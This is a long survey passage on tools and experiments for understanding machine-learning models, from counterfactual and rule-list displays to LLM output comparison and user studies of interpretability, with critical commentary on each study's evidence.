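Gomez and colleagues tried ViCE on a diabetes model and found that the model would no longer classify one patient as at risk if their blood pressure and skin thickness were slightly higher. They present this as an example of how the tool helps its expected users, such as doctors. The result is absurd as medical advice, but it might be more useful to a developer, who could investigate why the model lowers this patient's risk score when blood pressure rises.

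The longer ViCE example uses real applications for home equity credit. The model gave an arbitrarily chosen client a 29% chance of being a good risk. ViCE suggested more satisfactory accounts, a longer time since the last missed payment and slightly more recent credit inquiries. When the user locked the features that only time could change, ViCE suggested a longer average credit history, which also takes time. After the user locked that too, ViCE found no counterfactual within its limits. The example shows how someone might use the tool, but no actual applicant or loan officer took part.

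More recent tools for tabular data combine several methods. In *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis*, Schuler (2025) argues that the What-If Tool is flexible but takes programming skill to set up. Schuler's tool, SAInT, trains a set of models, selects the one with the lowest error, and measures how much of the variation in that model's output comes from each feature. Users can also click on a case to get a LIME explanation.

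Schuler demonstrates SAInT on data from 891 *Titanic* passengers. For two of the passengers, class and sex had the most influence on predicted survival, but across the whole dataset, the analysis ranked sex among the less important features. This is likely because the program stores sex as two columns, "male" and "female", and this kind of analysis normally varies columns independently. Many of its queries would then describe passengers who were both male and female, or neither. Someone who removed features based on that ranking could discard one of the best predictors of survival.

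### From columns to sentences

With tabular data, a user can change one input by setting glucose to 105. To probe a language model, the user has to decide which edit to a sentence counts as one change. The output may also be a paragraph instead of a score, and it may differ each time the model runs on the same text.

Early tools dealt mostly with language models that return a label. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) lets users edit text, see new predictions at once and compare two inputs or two models side by side. It can generate edits automatically, for example by swapping words for their opposites or translating a sentence into another language and back. It can also display some of a model's internals, so it isn't purely a black-box tool.

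Tenney and colleagues tested whether a model that classifies film reviews handles negation correctly. The model correctly classified all 56 test reviews containing the word "not", but that could have been luck or a shortcut. They deleted "not" from the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", and the prediction became strongly positive. When they restored "not" and changed "ultimate" to "worst", the prediction was mildly positive. These edits suggest that the model responds to the combination of words, which the 56 correct answers could not show, although two edits to one sentence are a very small test.

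Their study of pronouns used more systematic edits. Each sentence mentioned a worker, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer, and the model had to decide which of them a pronoun referred to. When the pronoun referred to the worker, and fewer than 25% of workers in that occupation are women, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns but only 37.5% of female ones. Changing the pronoun while keeping the rest of the sentence the same is similar to editing a single column in a table.

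Long free-text answers need a different display. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for developers who want to know whether a new language model is better than the current one. Both models answer the same few hundred or few thousand prompts, and a third model judges each pair of answers, usually several times, and gives reasons. The tool shows how often each model wins on different kinds of prompt, groups the judge's reasons into themes and lists phrases that one model uses much more than the other. Users can go from any of these summaries to the answers.

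More than 400 people at Google had used LLM Comparator by the time of the paper, and Kahng and colleagues watched six employees analyse their own recent model comparisons with it. One noticed that the new model returned only code, while the old one also explained it, then filtered for other coding prompts and found the same pattern. Another investigated a category with an unusually high win rate and found very short, problematic answers. An average score would have hidden both patterns. Some participants did not simply trust the judge model's scores. One hid the scores and tried to guess them, and another read the answers to check whether the judge was right.

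### One edited prompt is not enough

Rerunning a diabetes model on the same patient normally gives the same score, but a language model may respond differently each time to the same prompt. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 30% of the time, and a user rewords the request without changing that rate. If the user collects one response to each version, there is a 42% chance that the model will refuse one and answer the other. The user could easily conclude, wrongly, that the new wording made the difference. With 100 responses to each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 13 percentage points between the two refusal rates.

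Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers for *Beyond One Output*. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviour. Reading that many answers is slow, and the researchers often sampled only five to ten.

In *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) summarise many answers as a heatmap. Each column is one answer, each row is a topic, writing style or type of formatting, and the colour shows how strongly that feature is present in the answer. They asked a small Llama model the same philosophy question politely, neutrally and rudely, 100 times each. The model consistently answered the polite version. It often refused the rude version, as earlier research had suggested it might, but unexpectedly it often refused the neutral version too.

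In another test, Alnouri and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer as an African person or as a physically disabled person, then asked how much more light a telescope gathers than the eye. The correct answer is 10,000 times as much. The question is a good probe because the persona should not affect the answer, so any systematic difference is a fault. Some answers given in the African persona mentioned a lack of access to scientific equipment, and some were refusals. Alnouri and colleagues drew their examples from earlier studies, so the tests mainly show that the heatmaps can reproduce known patterns.

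Even repeated answers can mislead if the model does something between reading the prompt and replying. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B could call a program that counts the heavy atoms in a molecule. Under four of the five wordings of the instruction, the model called the program and answered correctly. When the researchers put the program's result directly into the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five. The wording therefore affected whether the model fetched the information, but someone who saw only the final answers might have concluded that the model was bad at chemistry.

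*Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) found many tools that compare two prompts or their outputs, but only one research tool, ChainForge, that compares the outputs of three or more prompts. None of the tools it examined supported debugging by comparing two versions of a prompt.

Some newer methods look for differences that nobody thought to test. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes one that only requires sending prompts to the models. Two models answer 1,000 prompts taken from real conversations, and another language model describes how each pair of answers differs. The program then groups similar descriptions and turns each group into a hypothesis, for example that one model gives more warnings. *BehaviorBox* (2025) searches for much finer differences by comparing how easily two models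 generate the same text. Tjuatja and Neubig found, for instance, that one model could be better at predicting "were" in "if you were".

With these methods, the user starts with a list of suspicions to test, rather than forming a suspicion and choosing an edit as usual. Controlled edits are still necessary, because a difference found in 1,000 ordinary conversations doesn't show which part of the prompt caused it.

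### Cases chosen by the people who built the tools

The glucose valley, the missing feature and the swapped measurements were real faults. The histogram confirmed the first, and the code confirmed the other two, which earlier checks had missed. These cases are good evidence that changing inputs and watching predictions can uncover serious problems.

These case reports are much weaker evidence of how often users find something by changing inputs. Wexler and colleagues tested early versions of the What-If Tool with four teams and eight individuals at their company, and later held a workshop for five beginners and another for more than 70 people. They chose three cases to report in detail, so readers can't tell how many other users found nothing, or spent a day investigating a strange curve that turned out to be harmless. Kahng and colleagues withheld details of the models and data at their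 participants' request, so outsiders can't check those findings.

None of these case reports had a comparison group either. The researcher who found the missing feature might have found it just as quickly with a few lines of code, or by spending an afternoon re-examining the model. A fair test would be to plant known faults in several models, randomly assign developers to use the new tool or their usual methods, and compare how many faults they found, how long they took and how many false alarms they raised.

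User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a test, as experiments by Reif and colleagues show. They built GROVE, which merges many answers from a language model into a branching graph, and compared it with a plain scrolling list. Participants recruited online used both displays, with different sets of answers. Their accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the graph when they judged which of two sets was more varied. With the list, it was about 6 points higher when they answered detailed questions about one set and 10 points higher when they looked for specific differences between two sets. Yet in all three experiments, participants said the graph was better for understanding the range and distribution of the answers.

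## Case reports from displaying many features at once

Prospector and the What-If Tool show one case or one feature at a time, so the user has to know roughly where to look, which is hard when a model has hundreds of features. If a hospital model uses 398 medications, the user has 398 charts to read, and covering every pair would take another 79,003 charts.

Separate charts also don't show how features combine in real people. Suppose a model predicts that patients on a heart drug and patients on a chemotherapy drug will be admitted to hospital. One chart per drug would show that each raises the score, but not how many patients take each drug, whether the same patients take both, or how often the model is right about each group. The two groups get the same prediction for different reasons, and the model may be reliable for only one of them.

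### Class Signatures

Krause and colleagues built Class Signatures to separate such groups. It handles features that are either present or absent and outcomes that are either yes or no, and it has four steps:

1. Model: train a classifier and collect its score for every case.
2. Contrast: set an upper and a lower threshold, and keep only the cases that score above the first or below the second.
3. Cluster: group the high-scoring cases by how similar their features are, then do the same for the low-scoring cases.
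4. Rank: order the features by how well they distinguish each group from the others.

The chart has a column for each group and a row for each medication. In each cell, a bar to the right shows the percentage of the group who take the medication, and a bar to the left shows the percentage who don't. Each bar's colour shows how many of those patients were actually admitted. A darker background marks a medication that distinguishes the groups well. If about 60% of every group take a painkiller, its row is pale. If 90% of one group and 5% of the others take a blood thinner, its row is dark, and the user can read off a rule such as "patients on the blood thinner tend to be admitted".

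The contrast step makes these patterns clearer by dropping the cases where the model's predictions are uncertain. Those are often the cases it gets wrong, so a developer looking for errors loses some of the most useful examples.

### Groups that described the patients, not the model

A year later, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) changed their approach in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, after finding that groups formed from prediction scores mostly reflected the structure of the data rather than the model's decisions.

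Suppose, for example, that a model predicts admission for anyone on a blood thinner and ignores every other drug. Some of these patients also take vitamins, and others take sleeping pills. The program uses the model's scores to choose which patients to cluster, but it groups them by their whole medication lists, so it may well split them into a vitamin group and a sleeping-pill group. The chart would then show vitamins and sleeping pills as highly distinctive, although neither affects the score.

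### Removing features until the decision flips

The 2017 replacement groups patients by what the model responds to. To find this out, the program edits each case and queries the model again. Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations*, trace the algorithm to David Martens and Foster Provost, who designed it for classifying documents. For a patient, it works like this:

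1. Record the model's score and the class it predicts.
2. Remove each medication in turn, by changing "present" to "absent", and query the model each time.
3. Keep the one removal that moves the score furthest towards the classification threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining medications until the predicted class flips.

The set of removed medications is the explanation for that patient. The program then groups all patients who have the same explanation.

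Suppose a model with three drugs predicts admission when the score is at least 0.5, and gives these scores:

| Drugs taken | A, B, C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A | B | C | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

For a patient on all three drugs, removing A lowers the score to 0.60, removing B lowers it to 0.70 and removing C lowers it to 0.80, so the program removes A. Removing B would then lower the score to 0.25 and removing C would lower it to 0.55, so the program removes B. The prediction flips to "not admitted", and the explanation is A and B. A patient who takes only A and B gets the same explanation and joins the same group, even though the first patient also takes C. A patient on A and C gets the explanation A, because removing A alone flips the prediction.

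These explanations are easy to misread. In this example, either drug is enough for the model to predict admission, so the program has to remove both to change the prediction. But the resulting explanation, "A and B", looks as if it means that both drugs are needed. Suppose another model predicts admission only for patients who take A and B together. Removing either drug changes that prediction, so the program stops after one removal and reports only A or only B, even though both are equally necessary.

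Some patients get no explanation. A patient who takes only C has a score of 0.25, so the model predicts that they will go home. Removing C lowers the score to 0.10, which is further from the threshold, and there is nothing else to remove. The algorithm can explain a prediction only by features that are present, so it can't report that a patient takes none of the drugs that matter.

For each explanation, the display shows how many patients share it, how many of them the model got wrong, and an odds ratio. Suppose 160 of the 200 patients who take A and B were admitted, so their odds of admission are 160 to 40, or 4. Of the other 1,800 patients, 600 were admitted, so their odds are 600 to 1,200, or 0.5. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 0.5, or 8. This ratio is calculated from recorded outcomes, so it helps the user check whether a combination that influences the model's predictions also goes with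 admission in reality. A large group with many errors and an odds ratio near 1 would be a good place to start looking for faults.

The user can move from a group to its patients' raw records. The team has published the code and a demonstration as the *Explanation Explorer*.

### The emergency department study

Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues developed this workflow during a long collaboration with machine learning and healthcare professionals, who used it on their own models. One model predicted whether emergency department patients would be admitted to hospital. Its data covered 5,980 patients and 398 medications, and its AUC on test data was close to 0.80.

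AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to a randomly chosen patient who wasn't, with a tie counting as half. This model ranked about four in five such pairs correctly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The team also worked with a much larger set of 154,580 patients, of whom 123,664 were in the test split. About half of the test patients (62,776) had no medication recorded. The test AUC was only 0.68, but it rose to 0.88 when the team added diagnoses to the features.

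The patients without medications probably explain much of the low first figure. A model given only medications receives the same input for all 62,776 of them, so it must give them the same score. If they make up half of the admitted patients and half of the others, a quarter of all pairs are ties, however good the model is for everyone else. Adding diagnoses lets the model distinguish between these patients. They are also a problem for the removal algorithm, since they have no drugs to remove.

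After removing the patients with no medication recorded, the team got an AUC of 0.80. They judged this model more useful than the one that scored 0.88. That seems right for anyone who wants to know how medications relate to admission, because the removed patients provide no information about that. Removing them also changed which patients the model was tested on, so the drop of 0.08 doesn't measure how much worse the model became.

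The higher score could also be misleading because of label leakage, which happens when a feature contains information about the outcome that would not be available at the time of the prediction. Suppose a hospital enters a detailed diagnosis only after admitting a patient. A model trained on finished records would learn to predict admission from the presence of a detailed diagnosis. It would do very well on test data, which contain the same clue, but would be useless when patients arrive, before they have a diagnosis. Medications can also leak the outcome if doctors order a certain drug only after deciding to admit the patient.

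Leakage raises AUC, so AUC can't reveal it, but a list of explanations might. If one drug on its own explains hundreds of predictions, with hardly any errors and a very large odds ratio, a doctor may recognise it as a drug that hospitals give after admission. The display doesn't show when the drug was ordered, so someone still has to know that or check it.

### Why "Dr." predicted a good review

Tamagnini and colleagues used the removal algorithm in a tool called Rivelo and tried it on Yelp reviews of doctors. They counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, leaving 4,356 reviews, about 76% of them positive. The features were the presence or absence of each of 2,965 words. A random forest trained on these features had an AUC of 0.875.

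Rivelo starts with the features instead of the groups. It lists the words that appear in the most explanations, and the user picks one to see every review it helps to explain. As expected, "friendly", "love" and "recommend" were near the top. "Dr." was also near the top, and it often explained a positive prediction by itself. The researchers read the reviews and found that people tended to write "Dr." and a name when they were pleased, and "the doctor" when they were not. The rule failed in reviews where "Dr." appeared without a name.

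The word "call" predicted negative reviews, because people mentioned calling the office when they had received poor help. "Great" was the most common word in the explanations, and the false positives among the reviews it explained included sarcasm and the phrase "not great". Tamagnini and colleagues suggest giving the classifier a way to detect negation. The problem may come from their deletion of very common words before training, since standard lists of such words often include "not". If their list did, no classifier trained on the remaining words could have distinguished "great" from "not great".

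In each of these examples, the researchers used the explanation to choose which reviews to read, and learned from those reviews why the model behaved as it did. A plain table of word weights would probably also have put "great" near the top, but it wouldn't have collected the reviews where "great" led the model to the wrong prediction. However, the researchers chose the examples themselves and had not tested Rivelo with users.

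### Curves for groups of cases

Removing a feature makes sense for a word or a drug but not for temperature, which is never absent. For numerical features, Britton (2019), in *VINE*, forms groups from ICE curves, which show how the prediction for each case changes with one feature. For each feature, the program:

1. groups the cases whose ICE curves have similar slopes;
2. fits a decision tree with a single split to each group, to find the one condition that best separates it from the other cases;
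3. merges groups whose conditions are nearly the same, such as "weight above 3" and "weight above 3.1";
4. draws an average curve for each group, with the partial dependence (PD) curve in black for comparison.

The opening screen shows a small chart for every feature. Important features are near the top and features with strong interactions are towards the right, so the user can quickly see which charts to open.

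Britton tested VINE on a model of hourly bicycle rentals, using a dataset with 17,379 rows. The PD curve for the hour of the day had peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE separated out weekends and holidays without the analyst having to suspect in advance that they differed from working days. On those days, rentals rose more steadily and the peaks were much smaller.

Other groups are harder to trust. For winter days, the model predicted a particularly large rise in rentals at warm temperatures, and Britton suggests that a company could profit by keeping more bicycles out in winter. But VINE computes its winter curve by setting the temperature of winter hours to values that rarely occur in winter. The earlier PD curve for bicycle rentals relied on the same kind of extrapolation.

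An early version also showed low predicted rentals for spring days between July and December. Britton recognises that such days are impossible and suggests either rejecting them with a rule when data come in or dropping the month or the season from the model. Dropping one would help, but a rule for incoming data might have nothing to reject, because the program itself creates spring days in December when it edits the month.

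Britton also checked VINE against Friedman's H-statistic, an existing measure of how strongly two features interact. In three datasets, 60% to 66% of VINE's conditions used one of the three features that interacted most strongly with the plotted feature, compared with 23% to 30% for features chosen at random.

A second test measured how well someone could predict the model's output from the charts alone. For each case, a program read the height of the curve that applied to it on every feature's chart, then added those heights to the average prediction. Predictions from VINE's curves were closer to the model's output than those from PD curves in all three datasets, and closer than those from the case's own ICE curves in two.

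The result for ICE curves is strange, since they contain more detail. Britton suspects that averaging the curves removes instabilities. A more likely cause is that the test adds the curves' heights together, which doesn't suit ICE curves. At a case's own feature value, its ICE curve already gives the model's exact prediction, including interactions. If two features interact, the effect of their interaction appears on both charts, and adding the heights counts it twice.

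*REPID* (2022) criticises VINE for finding the groups first and looking for a condition afterwards. That condition is a single split, which may describe a group badly, and in one of the paper's examples the groups don't look like sensible families of curves. VINE also doesn't measure or rank the interactions. *REPID* instead splits the cases by the values of other features, as GADGET does, so every region has an exact definition from the start.

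### Comparing models on the same cases

A developer choosing between models needs to know where they disagree as well as which is more accurate overall. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool developed at Uber that compares models in pairs. The tool needs only the inputs, the outputs and the true outcomes, so it also works on a fixed record of past predictions.

Each chart covers two models and one class, such as "written by Lovecraft". Each point is a case, with the first model's prediction on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. A point is on the right if the first model chose the class and on the left if it chose another. In the same way, it is at the top or bottom depending on the second model's choice. So the models agree on cases in the upper right and lower left quarters and disagree on those in the other two. Points further from the centre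 have higher scores. Blue points really belong to the class and red ones don't.

A data scientist used Manifold to compare 12 models that predicted whether Edgar Allan Poe, Mary Shelley or H. P. Lovecraft had written a passage. She selected passages that a simpler model had classified correctly but a neural network had confidently misattributed to Lovecraft. Most were by Poe. A second screen compared the words in these passages with those each author used, and showed that "old" was common in both the selected passages and Lovecraft's work. She concluded that removing "old" or reducing its weight might help.

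This is a reasonable guess, but the chart shows only that the word is common in both places, not that the network relied on it. Deleting "old" from the selected passages and querying the network again would test the idea. Manifold is widely usable because it works without queries, but for the same reason its explanations remain correlations until someone tests them. Zhang and colleagues say much the same, and treat the next round of model building as the test.

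They also propose scoring how well two models complement each other by subtracting the number of agreements from the number of disagreements and dividing the result by the number of cases. Two models that disagree on 300 of 1,000 cases score (300 − 700) / 1,000, or −0.4. A higher score is supposed to mean that combining the models is more worthwhile. But a model that guesses at random also disagrees often with a good model, so a developer should look at the colours of the points before combining the two.

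Ten of Uber's researchers, data scientists and engineers tried the tool on their own work and liked being able to compare models on the same cases. Two of the data scientists found the layout confusing at first, because scores on the left and bottom halves looked like negative probabilities.

### Displays of an imitation

All of these tools show the model's own outputs or statistics computed from them. Other tools display a surrogate, which is a model built to imitate the original. A surrogate can summarise much of the original's behaviour in a small space, but the user sees the surrogate's logic rather than the original model's.

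*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) imitates a classifier with a list of if-then rules. The program estimates how the features are distributed in the training data, generates new cases from that distribution and runs the classifier on them. It then trains the rule list on the classifier's predictions instead of the true outcomes. Because the classifier can label any number of generated cases, the rule list can have more training data than the classifier did.

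The display resembles Class Signatures, with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. A shaded range in a cell shows the condition the rule places on that feature. Each row also shows the rule's fidelity to the model and the model's errors on the cases the rule covers, so the user can tell whether a rule is wrong because it misrepresents the model or because the model itself is wrong.

Ming and colleagues measured fidelity on seven datasets. For neural networks and support vector machines trained on records of 768 diabetes patients, the rule lists matched the model's predictions in about 90% of cases. For a larger set of income records, they matched in 93% to 97% of cases. Generating more cases raised fidelity but made the lists much longer. Ming and colleagues advise adding cases until fidelity is good enough or the list becomes too long to read, and they give 60 rules as an example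 of a limit.

Even a faithful list is easy to misread, because a rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule has matched. In one hypothetical scenario, a medical student studies a list for a breast cancer model. The first rule predicts cancer if a score for marginal adhesion is above 5. The third predicts a benign result if a score for the texture of the nucleus is 1 or lower. She concludes that she could quickly identify benign cells by their texture. But the list would classify a cell with an adhesion score of 8 and a texture score of 1 as cancerous, because the first rule applies before the third.

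In a second example, the researchers used the rules to find patients whose diabetes a neural network was likely to miss. They filtered out everyone with an obvious sign of high or low risk, such as very high glucose. The network was right on only 56% of the 62 remaining patients, compared with 79% of the training data as a whole. The researchers then added 31 training cases from this group and retrained the network. Average accuracy on the test set rose from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more patients classified correctly out of 192. The gain may be partly luck, but the filter did find a group that the network often misclassified.

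LIME, the surrogate for single cases introduced earlier, explains one case at a time, and nobody can read thousands of separate explanations to understand a whole model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a way for the program to choose a few cases whose explanations represent the model without repeating each other. If two patients' scores depend on glucose and BMI and a third patient's depends on family history, a user with time for two explanations should see the third patient's and one of the other two. This gives a quick overview, but unlike a list of groups, it doesn't show how many patients each explanation applies to.

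*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's random sampling also makes each explanation uncertain. A selection of cases based on those explanations is therefore uncertain too.

### Recent designs

Many newer tools help users search for groups instead of giving them a fixed set. *Divisi* (2025) runs a fast, approximate search for interesting subgroups in data with many features. The user can change what counts as interesting, refine a subgroup and see on a map how far the subgroups overlap. Overlap matters because ten alarming subgroups may all contain the same 50 patients. Thirteen practitioners thought aloud while using the tool, and *Divisi* reports that the tool helped them uncover surprising patterns and explore the data more thoroughly.

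*XplainAct* (2025) first explains a single case using LIME or SHAP. SHAP starts at the average prediction and shows how much each feature moves the case's prediction above or below it. A slider then widens the view to include as many of the most similar cases as the user wants. These cases have similar features, but the model may not treat them alike, so the weakness that Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues found in Class Signatures could reappear here.

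Explanation methods can also disagree about which features matter. *GRANITE* (2026) proposes dividing the feature space into non-overlapping regions, usually with a decision tree, and computing each explanation within a region to reduce the disagreement. A method that explains a 70-year-old's score by comparing her with the whole population would then compare her only with people in her region. Agreement is reassuring, but methods that agree can still both be misleading.

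*RuleExplorer* (2024) also displays rules as a matrix, but it only handles models made of many decision trees, while RuleMatrix handles any classifier. RuleExplorer first shows a small set of representative rules, and the user can zoom in to see more.

### Computing time, missing groups and long explanations

These displays need far more computation than a single curve. Rivelo needs 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 90 queries for a review with 20 known words and a five-word explanation, and it took about three hours to process its 4,356 reviews. VINE compares every pair of ICE curves, about 151 million comparisons per feature for the bicycle data, and doubling the number of rows quadruples the work. RuleMatrix took about 30 minutes to learn a list from 200,000 cases with 14 features.

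One way to save time is to compute only what the user asks for. Five features with 20 values each have 3.2 million combinations, and the model's output for each combination must be averaged over many rows. In *A Visual Analytics Conceptual Framework for Explorable and Steerable Partial Dependence Analysis*, Angelini, Blasilli and colleagues let the user build up a partial dependence analysis step by step and steer it towards the features that look interesting. The user may then miss an interaction between features that look uninteresting separately.

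The removal algorithm needs features that can be absent. A developer could turn glucose into a yes-or-no feature such as "above 140", but the result would depend on the cut-off, and the display couldn't show a jump in risk at 180. VINE, by contrast, works best with numbers. A category with many values, such as the name of a drug, becomes a confusing array of yes-or-no columns.

Like single-feature curves, all these displays need features that the reader can understand. A group of patients who share the explanation "medication code 2271" is no help until someone looks up the code. Ming and colleagues accept that this limits RuleMatrix in areas such as image classification and speech recognition.

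Rivelo discards any explanation of more than five words, because users would struggle to read it. At first this left 36% of the reviews unexplained. The researchers then let the program remove words even when removing them didn't immediately change the score, in case a later removal did, and put back any that turned out not to matter. This reduced the unexplained share to about 23%.

The missing reviews are unlikely to be a random sample. A review that describes a doctor as great, friendly, caring, thorough, gentle and wonderful may stay positive after the program removes any five of those words, so it gets no explanation. A lukewarm review whose only positive word is "great" gets one immediately. The display may therefore leave out some of the model's most confident predictions, and a user who counts the groups shown would underestimate how often the model relies on many words at once.

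## Experiments on whether people understand models better

Experimenters test whether a display helps people in general, not just the users its builders chose to report on. They show different groups different displays of the same model, give everyone the same task and compare the results.

### What the experiments measure

Understanding a model can mean several things. Many experimenters test whether people can predict its output, a task called simulation. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new patient and guesses the diabetes model's score. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees a patient and the score, then guesses the new score if the glucose level drops from 160 to 140. Other experimenters quiz people about the model, count how many of its mistakes they catch, or check whether they make better decisions with its help. Many ask people how well they understand the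 model or how much they trust it.

A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a model gives too much weight to BMI. A doctor who has learned its rule will predict its scores well, but may accept an inflated score because she expected it. A colleague who ignores the display and copies every score may make better decisions than he would without the model, if it is usually more accurate than he is. Someone who knows a lot about diabetes can often predict an accurate model's output without learning anything about the model.

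### Internals, examples and sliders

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared black-box and white-box displays of the same model. The 199 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and about 70% had little or no knowledge of algorithms. The model sorted applicants for a master's programme into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept, by adding up 15 weighted attributes such as test scores.

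Each participant got one of five web pages. The static black-box page showed 20 applicants and the model's decision on each. On the interactive black-box page, people could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change. The two white-box pages added a bar chart of how the weighted attributes summed to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions asked how the model would classify an applicant, and others asked which change would help an applicant most. Three questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, because almost anyone would guess that a higher grade average helps, even without understanding the model.

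| Page | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

People who browsed past decisions scored only half a question higher, which could easily be chance. Being able to edit the inputs helped much more. People with the interactive black-box page scored about one question higher than people who saw the model's internals but couldn't edit anything.

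Cheng and colleagues estimate that interactivity helped people answer about two more questions correctly, and that showing the model's internals helped them answer about one more. Both figures look too high, because they match the group averages only if the control group is counted among the static black-box users. Leaving the control group out gives gains of about 1.6 questions for interactivity and 0.7 for the internals. With roughly 40 people per group, a gain of 0.7 is only just distinguishable from chance.

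Participants also spent about four minutes longer on the interactive pages than on the static ones. They had no time limit, so some of their gain may come from extra study rather than from the sliders. Some may also have answered quiz questions by entering a profile into the page and reading off the decision, which would show that the tool is useful but not that they understood the model.

None of the pages changed how much people trusted the model. One participant thought it reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision", an objection that no chart of the model's behaviour could resolve. People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their quiz scores. Those with more technical experience felt they understood the model better and trusted it more, but they scored no higher.

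Using a linear model favoured the white-box pages, because a single bar chart could show the model's whole calculation. This would be impossible for a large neural network.

### Predicting the model when it is wrong

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used another method to stop people from succeeding through knowledge of the subject. They picked equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so a participant who always gave the correct answer would match the model only half the time.

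Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants predicted a model's outputs without explanations, then studied explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the forward test, the explanations were for other cases, so they could not reveal the answers.

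The researchers tested five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 predictions from people. For the census records, LIME raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71%, though the true gain could plausibly be between 2 and 20 points. For the film reviews, LIME raised it by 1 point. The only other clear result came from a neural network that explains each of its predictions by showing a similar example it has learned. It raised people's accuracy on edited cases by 9.5 points, but it can only explain its own predictions, not those of other models.

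Even these two successes are slightly uncertain. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, some of them overlapping, and about one of the 20 would look significant by chance alone.

A correct explanation may not help people predict a model's output. In one case, the model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the explanation was a rule that the word "bittersweet" was enough for this prediction. Participants then had to predict the output for a version that had "teary" instead of "bittersweet" and a few other changes. The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help them tell that the prediction would become negative.

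Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. An explanation that combined four methods scored 5.1 out of 7 on the census records, one of the highest ratings, but made participants only 0.3 points more accurate at predicting the model. The study found no evidence that people predicted the model better when they rated its explanations higher. Similarly, Reif and colleagues found that people preferred a graph that made them less accurate at some tasks.

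### When seeing the weights hides a mistake

People can predict a model's output and still not notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a linear model. In the main comparison, the model had either two or eight features, and its weights were either shown or hidden. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation could account for differences between the groups.

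The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw these two weights were the best at predicting the model's output, and people who saw all eight weights of the larger version were the worst. Yet people who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

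Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. They knew how the model had reached its price, but they were less likely to correct for the odd layout.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they met the model. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards the model's prediction:

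weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction and scores 0.5. Scores were about the same for the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. Seeing the weights also no longer did harm. The harm returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

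Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with numbers and drew their attention away from the apartment. Both remedies fit this explanation because they made people look at the apartment. In the first two experiments, people also guessed the model's price just before giving their own. Those who could see the weights guessed it more accurately, so they may have anchored on a guess that was too high.

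These results don't show that black-box displays help people find errors. The people with the hidden model had no curves or sliders, only a series of apartments with the model's predictions, much like the static black-box page that barely helped in the admissions experiment. The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its weights, which clearly showed the large bonus for bathrooms. Visible weights can therefore help people find a model's faults, even though they can distract people who are pricing an apartment.

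### How data scientists question a model

Professionals might be expected to do better than students and online workers. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, began by asking nine machine learning researchers and practitioners what people should be able to ask a model. The answers came down to six kinds of question, here applied to a model of house prices:

- Why did this house get this price?
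- What distinguishes these five houses and their prices?
- How would the price change with an extra bedroom?
- Which other houses are similar?
- Where is the model likely to be wrong?
- Which features matter most overall?

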